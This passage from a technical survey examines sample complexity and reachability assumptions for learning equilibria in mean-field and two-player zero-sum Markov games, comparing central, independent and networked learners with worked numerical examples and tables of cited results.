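A learner needs of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates, with waits of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, to reach an expected error of ε in every value, up to a term of order $1/\sqrt N$ and terms for differences between policies. The explicit constants are again very large. For the random policy with crowding and $\gamma = 0.95$, the theorem requires a wait of at least 223 steps, so a learner uses fewer than one in 200 transitions. Guaranteeing a noise term below 0.1 takes more than a trillion updates, and guaranteeing a population term below 0.1 takes more than $10^{17}$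 learners. The population term contains $1/\delta_{\text{mix}}^3$, so it is even more sensitive than (15) to a state that is hard to reach.

### One controller or many independent learners

The learners' goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which no learner can gain by changing only its own policy. In the mean-field version, a policy $\pi^*$ is optimal for a learner facing the distribution $\mu^*$, and $\mu^*$ is the stable distribution when everyone follows $\pi^*$. When all $N$ learners in the finite game play $\pi^*$, they are at an equilibrium up to an error of order $1/\sqrt N$.

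After estimating values, a learner makes one policy update. In each state $s$ it chooses the action probabilities $u$ that maximise

$$\sum_a u(a)\, q(s,a) + h(u) - \frac{1}{2\eta}\|u - \pi(\cdot \mid s)\|_2^2 ,$$

where $q$ are the estimated values, $h$ is the regulariser and η is a learning rate. The last term keeps the new policy close to the old one. If the regulariser is strong enough, exact updates reduce the distance to $\pi^*$ by a constant factor $c_1 < 1$, so of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ updates are enough.

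With central learning, a controller estimates values from one learner's trajectory and gives the new policy to everyone. The total number of time steps is the product of the number of policy updates, value updates per policy and steps per wait, which is of order

$$\frac{\log^2(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for an expected policy error of $\varepsilon + O(1/\sqrt N)$. Yardim and colleagues compare this with rates of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ and $\varepsilon^{-4A}$ for earlier methods, which could also manipulate the population.

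With independent learning, every learner uses only its own trajectory. The theorem then requires of order $\varepsilon^{-(2+a)}$ steps up to logarithms, where $a \ge 0$ depends on the game. The learners begin with the same policy, but they see different random transitions, so their estimates and policies drift apart. Different policies change the population, which adds errors to the next value estimates and can drive the policies further apart. In the proof, the average difference between policies after $k$ updates satisfies

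$$\mathbb E[\Delta_{k+1}] \le c_2\, \mathbb E[\Delta_k] + \text{new estimation error}.$$

If $c_2 < 1$, the differences stay proportional to the estimation error, and independent learning has the same rate as central learning. If $c_2 > 1$, they can grow by a factor $c_2^K$ over the $K = \log(8/\varepsilon)/\log(1/c_1)$ policy updates. This factor is a power of $1/\varepsilon$. To compensate, the learners have to make their value estimates more accurate by the same factor, and the number of samples grows with its square. The result is

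$$a = \frac{2\log c_2}{\log(1/c_1)} .$$

For example, if $c_1 = 1/2$ and $c_2 = 2$, then $a = 2$ and the rate is $\varepsilon^{-4}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, differences can grow 128-fold over the seven policy updates, and each value estimate needs about 16,000 times as many updates as in the central case.

Yardim and colleagues note that the gap may be an artefact of their analysis, and the constants support this. With the numbers used above, $c_2$ can be below 1 only if the regulariser's strength, measured as the modulus of strong concavity of $h$, exceeds four million, while rewards are at most 1. A regulariser that strong would make learners choose almost at random, whatever the rewards.

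Even much weaker regularisation changes the game the learners solve. With an entropy bonus of weight τ, the resulting policy is an approximate equilibrium of the original mean-field game, with error at most $\tau \ln A/(1-\gamma)$. For two actions and $\gamma = 0.95$, keeping this bound below 0.1 requires τ to be at most about 0.007. At that τ, if one action is worth 1 more than the other, the equilibrium policy takes the worse one with probability $e^{-1/\tau}$, or about $10^{-60}$. The exploration floor is still positive, but it is too small for (14) to give a useful constant.

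### Learners that exchange policies

Learners can limit the drift without a controller by communicating with each other. Benjamin and Abate (2023), in *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games*, keep the same four assumptions, including sufficient mixing as Yardim and colleagues stated it. After each policy update, the learners communicate for $C$ rounds. In each round, every learner sends its policy and a numerical score to its neighbours in a network, then adopts one of the policies it has seen, with higher-scoring policies more likely to be chosen.

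If the learners ignore the scores and choose at random, the guarantee is the same as for independent learning. If the scores matter but are unrelated to the quality of the policies, some policies spread and others disappear, leaving fewer distinct policies in the population. This reduces Δ, and the error bound lies between those for central and independent learning.

On a fixed, connected network where the highest score always wins, Benjamin and Abate estimate that the fraction of the gap to central learning that remains is about

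$$\left(1 - \frac1d\right)^C \quad \text{for } C < d,$$

where $d$ is the network's diameter, the largest number of links on a shortest path between two learners. With $d = 10$, one round leaves 90% of the gap and five rounds leave 59%. After ten rounds the highest-scoring policy has reached everyone, and the gap is zero. This compares upper bounds, so it does not determine how much faster the learners actually improve.

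The experiments use a different algorithm because the settings required by the theorems made all three kinds of learning impractically slow. Benjamin and Abate cut the wait to a single step and store transitions in a buffer so that learners can reuse them in random order. Without the buffer, the learners did not seem to learn at all. They also reduce the regulariser to zero, which removes the assumption that kept every action's probability above a floor. Finally, they set each score to an estimate of the policy's return, so that better policies tend to spread.

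In one grid-world task, learners receive rewards for gathering at any location. With one round of communication, networked learners clearly outperformed independent ones, which hardly improved. At all but the shortest communication range, the networked learners matched and sometimes beat central learning. These results show that learning can work without the long waits, but the theorems do not cover the algorithm when it runs without them.

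Benjamin and Abate (2024), in *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation*, replace the tables of values with neural networks. Policies can then depend on the population's distribution, which learners estimate from what they see nearby and what their neighbours report. Networked learners often outperformed central ones. A central controller produces one new policy at a time, whereas a network produces many and can spread the best. The theoretical argument for this advantage relies on strong assumptions that do not always hold.

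*Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (Benjamin and Abate, 2025) later studied a cooperative version, in which learners maximise the population's average reward and estimate it by pooling rewards with their neighbours. The paper argues that communication speeds up learning, but leaves proofs of convergence and sample complexity to future work. It also leaves open how the method performs when transitions depend on the population. In its experiments, learners affect each other's rewards but not each other's transitions, so $K_\mu = 0$ and a learner whose fixed policy depends only on its own state follows an ordinary Markov chain. The experiments therefore do not test whether reachability still holds when a learner's transitions depend on the others.

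## Many learners: when each can reach every state and estimation still fails

The 2023 population theorem assumes that every learner can reach every state and that the population settles. A constructed example shows what can happen if only the first assumption holds. Each of $N$ learners, with $N$ odd, is in state 0 or state 1. If most are in state 1, each learner is in state 1 at the next step with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If most are in state 0, that probability is 0.1.

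From any joint start, a learner is in either state one step later with probability at least 0.1, so every learner satisfies bounded-time reachability with $T = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$. By symmetry, each learner also spends half its time in each state in the long run. But the majority flips only if more than half of the learners make the unlikely move at the same step, and by Chernoff's bound the probability of this is at most

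$$\left(2\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9}\right)^N = 0.6^N \approx e^{-0.51N}. \tag{17}$$

| Learners | Probability of a flip per step | Average wait for a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 steps |
| 3 | 0.028 | 36 steps |
| 11 | 0.0003 | 3,400 steps |
| 31 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 150 million steps |
| 101 | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁴ | 9 × 10²³ steps |

With 101 learners, a computer simulating a billion steps per second would take about 27 million years, on average, to produce one flip. In any feasible run, each learner therefore spends about 0.9 or 0.1 of its time in state 1, depending on the first majority. After 10,000 steps, the standard deviation around that value is 0.003. Pooling the records of all 101 learners reduces the standard deviation to 0.0003 but does not correct the value.

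A single learner that crossed slowly between two regions made the same error, but it could notice that it had stayed in one region. Here every learner keeps moving between both states, and its record looks like a series of independent draws.

The minorization argument fails at its second step. For a single learner with these constants, each step multiplies the distance between the distributions from any two starts by at most $1 - S\delta = 0.8$. In the population, a learner's distributions from opposite majorities are at distance 0.8 after the first step and remain there after the second, because each learner's move depends on the majority, which has not changed. The argument does apply to the joint state of all learners, but it then guarantees only a factor of at most $1 - 0.2^N$.

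### How strongly learners follow the majority

The sudden jump at one half is not essential. Let $x$ be the share of learners in state 1, and let each learner's probability of being there next be

$$g(x) = \frac12 + k\left(x - \frac12\right),$$

cut off at 0.1 and 0.9. Every $k \ge 0$ gives the same reachability constants as before. One step multiplies the L1 distance between two population distributions by at most $k$, so the population update is a contraction if $k < 1$.

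At $k = 0.8$, the expected share moves 20% closer to one half at each step, for any number of learners. With 101 learners and 10,000 steps, a learner's visit frequency has a standard deviation of 0.0055 around the correct value, slightly more than the 0.005 for 10,000 flips of a fair coin.

At $k = 2$, a very large population has stable shares at 0.1 and 0.9 and an unstable one at 0.5. To cross from 0.9 to 0.1, the share must first fall below 0.7, which has probability at most $e^{-0.15N}$ per step. The wait is again exponential in $N$, although the transition probabilities are now Lipschitz. In the borderline case $k = 1$, every share between 0.1 and 0.9 is stable. Only chance moves the share, and it takes on the order of $N$ steps to wander from one end of this range to the other.

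Contraction is sufficient for good estimates but not necessary. Suppose each learner moves with probability 0.9 to the state that the minority occupied. In a large population, the share of learners in each state then alternates between about 0.9 and 0.1. Yet each learner's visit frequency for either state approaches one half from any start, because the alternating shares average to one half.

### How many learners the mean-field approximation needs

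A majority rule can also make the mean field a poor approximation of a finite population. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) measures the error by exploitability, the most that one of $N$ learners can gain by deviating from the mean-field equilibrium policy while the others follow it.

The lower bounds use games with six states, in which a steep but continuous majority rule sends learners to the left or the right. In the mean field, half of the population is on each side at every even step. In a finite population, chance creates an imbalance of order $1/\sqrt N$, and the rule can multiply it by about five every two steps. With a million learners, an imbalance of 0.001 takes four or five such rounds to reach the size of the whole population. All learners are then on the same side, where the mean-field policy performs badly, and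 they lose more with every further step. Over a horizon of $H$ steps, exploitability is of order $H$ unless $N$ is at least of order $2^H$.

There is a matching kind of upper bound. If one step multiplies distances between populations by at most $L$, the exploitability is at most of order

$$\frac{H^2\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1})}{\sqrt N}.$$

This is polynomial in the horizon if $L \le 1$ and exponential if $L > 1$. When the population affects only rewards and not transitions, $L$ is at most 1.

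For discounted rewards and a stationary equilibrium, Yardim and colleagues prove that exploitability with $N$ learners is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3}/\sqrt N$ if the population update never increases L1 distances under any policy. Without that condition, they construct games whose exploitability is at least of order $N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)}$ for $\gamma > 1/\sqrt2$. At $\gamma = 0.95$ this is $N^{-0.074}$, so halving exploitability can take about 12,000 times as many learners, compared with four times as many under the upper bound. Even the upper bound falls to 0.1 only with 6.4 billion learners, ignoring its hidden constant.

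The problem remains even when the transition probabilities are known. Finding a policy's stationary distribution for a single learner means solving linear equations, but for a population the equation $\mu = \Gamma_\pi(\mu)$ is nonlinear, and finding even an approximate solution is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that includes computing Nash equilibria, and most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves its hardest members. The proof turns an arithmetic circuit into a population by giving each gate a state whose share of learners represents the gate's output. If the update $\Gamma_\pi$ is a contraction, repeating it finds the stable distribution.

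### Herding games

Many convergence proofs for mean-field games also assume that another map is a contraction. This map takes a population distribution to the distribution that the best policy against it produces. If it is a contraction, the game has only one equilibrium, but games in which learners benefit from doing what others do often have several.

*Learning in Herding Mean Field Games* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. A learner reaches the state it chooses with probability 3/4, and its reward is the share of the population in its current state. Everyone choosing the first state is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing the second. Choosing at random is also an equilibrium, because both states then give a reward of 1/2.

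Their method drops the contraction of this map. Let $J(\pi, \mu)$ be the long-run reward per step of a learner that follows π in a population distributed as μ, and let $\mu_\pi$ be the stable distribution when everyone follows π. A game is fully herding if there is a constant $\rho > 0$ such that for all policies π and π′

$$J(\pi,\mu_\pi) - J(\pi',\mu_{\pi'}) \;\le\; \rho\,\big[J(\pi,\mu_\pi) - J(\pi',\mu_\pi)\big].$$

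The left side is the loss per learner if the whole population switches from π to π′, and the bracket is the loss of one learner that switches alone. If π gives the highest reward when everyone uses it, the left side is never negative, so no learner can gain by switching alone and π is an equilibrium. In the two-state example, the condition holds with $\rho = 2$ because the right side exceeds the left by $\sum_s (\mu_\pi(s) - \mu_{\pi'}(s))^2$.

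For fully herding games, Zeng and colleagues prove that their algorithm comes within ε of an equilibrium at some point in a run of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm updates the policy, the values and an estimate of the population distribution together at every step. If the condition holds only after adding $\kappa\|\pi - \pi'\|$ to the right side, the error gains a term of order $\sqrt\kappa$. Any game with Lipschitz rewards and transitions satisfies the condition for some κ, but this term may be too large for the guarantee to be useful.

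The result does not apply to the majority example. The theorem still assumes that a learner's chain mixes at a common rate for every policy and every fixed population, and that the map from the fixed population to the chain's stationary distribution is a contraction. The contraction assumption fails in the majority example for $k \ge 1$. In the two-state herding game, the population does not affect transitions, so each policy has one stable distribution and the several equilibria come from the rewards alone. The majority example differs because a single policy has several stable distributions.

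A second example in the paper shows why these assumptions matter. A learner in state 0 that chooses to move reaches state 1 with probability $m/(1+m)$, where $m$ is the share of the population already there. A learner in state 1 returns with probability 1/2. The game is fully herding, but if state 1 is empty, no learner can ever enter it. When everyone chooses to move, $m = 0$ and $m = 1/3$ are both stable, so the game violates both assumptions, and the convergence theorem does not cover it.

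The algorithm also needs more control than a member of a real population has. It sets the population to its current estimate when it samples each transition, which is possible in a simulator. The learners in the 2023 theorem observe one run of the actual population.

### What exactly the learners estimate

An estimate for a population can target one learner's visits, the share of learners in each state at a given time, or the joint configuration, meaning the state of every learner. A guarantee for one target may not hold for another. In the majority example, each learner visits both states often while the population hardly changes. Conversely, if half of the learners stay in state 0 forever and the rest stay in state 1, the population's distribution is constant, but no learner's own visits reveal it.

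The joint configuration is much harder to estimate than the other two, even when the learners don't interact. An example is 20 independent learners that follow the random policy in the original three-state process, without crowding.

| Target | Possible values | Long-run probability that it is "state 1" or "all in state 1" |
|---|---|---|
| One learner's state | 3 | 1/4 |
| Number of learners in each state | 231 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |
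| Joint configuration | 3.5 billion | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |

All 20 learners are in state 1 together about once in a trillion steps. As before, the guarantee for a joint configuration is only $\delta^N$.

The population's shares are still easy to estimate, because configurations as extreme as this one contribute almost nothing to their average. 10,000 independent draws are also enough to estimate the full distribution over the 231 possible counts with an expected L1 error of at most 0.15, by the bound for independent draws. But those draws would leave nearly all of the 3.5 billion joint configurations unseen.

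Estimation fails because the configurations are too numerous and too rare, not because mixing is slow. The joint distribution's distance from stationarity is at most the sum of the learners' individual distances, so the 20 learners together are within 1/4 of stationarity after six steps.

The rewards determine what needs to be estimated. In an anonymous game, the learner's own state and the share of the population in each state are enough. If the reward depends on the positions of $k$ particular learners, the relevant joint state has $S^k$ possible values, and if the learners are independent, each value has a guaranteed probability of only $\delta^k$.

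### A shared state that an opponent can block

In a stochastic game, also called a Markov game, all players share one state, and the next state depends on everyone's actions, so a player's own exploration may be useless.

In one two-player game with three states, the process moves from state 1 or 2 to state 3 only if both players choose to enter. Otherwise it moves from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1. In state 3 it stays with probability 1/2 and moves to state 1 or 2 with probability 1/4 each, regardless of the players' choices. If both players choose at random, the process spends 1/3 of its time in each state in the long run. If the opponent never chooses to enter, the process started in state 1 alternates between states 1 and 2, whatever the first player does.

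Both players need an exploration floor to rule this out. With a floor of 0.05 each, the probability of entering can still be as low as $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ per step, so the average wait can be as long as 400 steps. The population bound (14) required a floor only for the learner, because no other learner could block its moves.

An opponent may have good reason to block. Suppose each step in state 3 gives the first player a reward of 1 and the opponent a reward of $-1$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the game's value is 0 from states 1 and 2, and 1.82 from state 3. If the opponent blocks, a first player that starts in state 1 never visits state 3 and so can't estimate that state's value from data, although the player loses nothing by not knowing the value.

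### Reachability in zero-sum learning results

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Several algorithms let two players learn such a game independently from one trajectory. Each player observes the state and its own action and payoff, but not the opponent's action. The usual measure of success for policies $x$ and $y$ is the duality gap,

$$\mathrm{Gap}(x,y) = \max_s \Big\{ \max_{x'} V^{x',y}(s) - \min_{y'} V^{x,y'}(s) \Big\},$$

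where $V^{x,y}(s)$ is the first player's discounted reward from state $s$. The expression in braces is the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating. Because of the maximum over $s$, the players must also do well in states that one of them may prefer to avoid, and most analyses therefore assume that neither player can block a state.

*Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gave an early algorithm with a finite-time guarantee for the players' final policies. The paper assumes that under every pair of stationary policies, the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most some finite $L$. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023) makes the same assumption but does not require the players to know $L$ or to coordinate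 their updates.

Such an $L$ exists exactly when every pair of deterministic policies induces an irreducible chain. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2021) calls such a game irreducible, and warns that learning may fail to reach equilibrium if the game has an absorbing state. The blocking game has no absorbing state but is not irreducible. If the game is known, we can easily check irreducibility with the elimination procedure for a single decision maker, because a pair of deterministic policies is one deterministic policy of a controller that chooses both actions.

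The algorithm in Zhang (2026), *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, relies directly on the assumption. It divides the trajectory into covers, each of which ends once every state has supplied at least one transition. Within a cover, the players improve their policies while holding fixed the value estimates that define their goals. They revise these estimates only when the cover ends, so every state's policy is updated at least once before the goals change. Under the assumption, a cover takes on the order of $L + 1$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. If an opponent prevents visits to a state, the cover never ends and the players never revise the value estimates again.

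The blocking game does satisfy a weaker condition. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, assume only that some pair of policies induces an irreducible and aperiodic chain. They show that every pair with exploration floors $p_1$ and $p_2$ then mixes, with a mixing time of at most

$$\frac{t_b}{(p_1 p_2)^{T}\, \mu_{b,\min}},$$

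where $t_b$, $T$ and $\mu_{b,\min}$ are the mixing time, the first time at which all transition probabilities are positive, and the smallest stationary share for the exploring pair. When both players choose at random in the blocking game, these are 3, 2 and 1/3. With floors of 0.05 the bound is 1.44 million steps. A pair that avoids entering as strictly as these floors allow mixes in 277 steps.

In their algorithm the floor comes from a softmax rule, which chooses an action with estimated value $q$ with probability proportional to $e^{q/\tau}$. The algorithm needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples, up to logarithms, but the players approach an equilibrium only up to a smoothing bias proportional to the temperature $\tau$. Lowering $\tau$ reduces this bias but also lowers the floor, the same trade-off as lowering the entropy bonus in a mean-field game. In a game with one state, two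 actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, keeping the bias bound below 0.1 requires $\tau$ of about 0.07, which gives a guaranteed floor of about $10^{-12}$.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, identify this lack of exploration as the reason the earlier bounds were not polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ for a true equilibrium. They add explicit exploration and obtain a bound of order $\varepsilon^{-8}$. But according to Zhang, this result requires the bound $L$ for every pair of policies and aperiodicity for every deterministic pair. With only one exploring pair, floors proportional to $\varepsilon$ would add a factor of $\varepsilon^{-2T}$ to the mixing-time bound above, and $T$ depends on the game. *Two-Timescale Q-Learning with Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2023) similarly notes that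 under the one-pair condition the rate depends implicitly on the transition probabilities.

*Learning In Zero-sum Markov Games* also requires bounded reachability and mixing time for only one policy, which the players need not know. It replaces the usual entropy bonus with one from the Tsallis family of entropies. For some members of this family, the probability of poor actions falls only polynomially as the bonus shrinks.

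Cai and colleagues also prove a result with no reachability assumption, but for a weaker goal called path convergence. It counts only the states that the players visit, and measures how far their choices there are from optimal if both play the equilibrium afterwards. This error, averaged over $t$ steps, falls like $t^{-1/10}$. In the blocking game, the guarantee covers play in states 1 and 2 but may not cover state 3.

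| Work | Reachability assumption | Error after t steps, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues (2021) | hitting times at most L for every pair | $t^{-1/8}$, final policies |
| Cai and colleagues (2023) | the same | $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$ for any ν > 0, every step |
| Cai and colleagues (2023) | none | $t^{-1/10}$, path convergence only |
| Chen and colleagues (2023) | one irreducible, aperiodic pair | $t^{-1/2}$ plus smoothing bias, final policies |
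| Chen and colleagues (2024) | hitting times at most L and aperiodicity | $t^{-1/8}$, final policies, on average |
| Zhang (2026) | hitting times at most L for every pair | $t^{-1/4}$, every step |

Among guarantees that hold at every step, Zhang's rate reduces the number of steps needed for a gap of ε in a fixed game from order $\varepsilon^{-(9+\nu)}$ to order $\varepsilon^{-4}$. A lower bound of order $t^{-1/4}$ is known for games with a single state, though it uses a slightly different measure of error. Zhang's bound still depends steeply on the game, since it is proportional to $(A+B)(L+1)^{1/4}/(1-\gamma)^{9/4}$, where $A$ and $B$ are the two players' numbers of actions. With two actions each, $L = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, it guarantees a gap of 0.1 only after about $10^{16}$ steps, even ignoring constants and logarithms.
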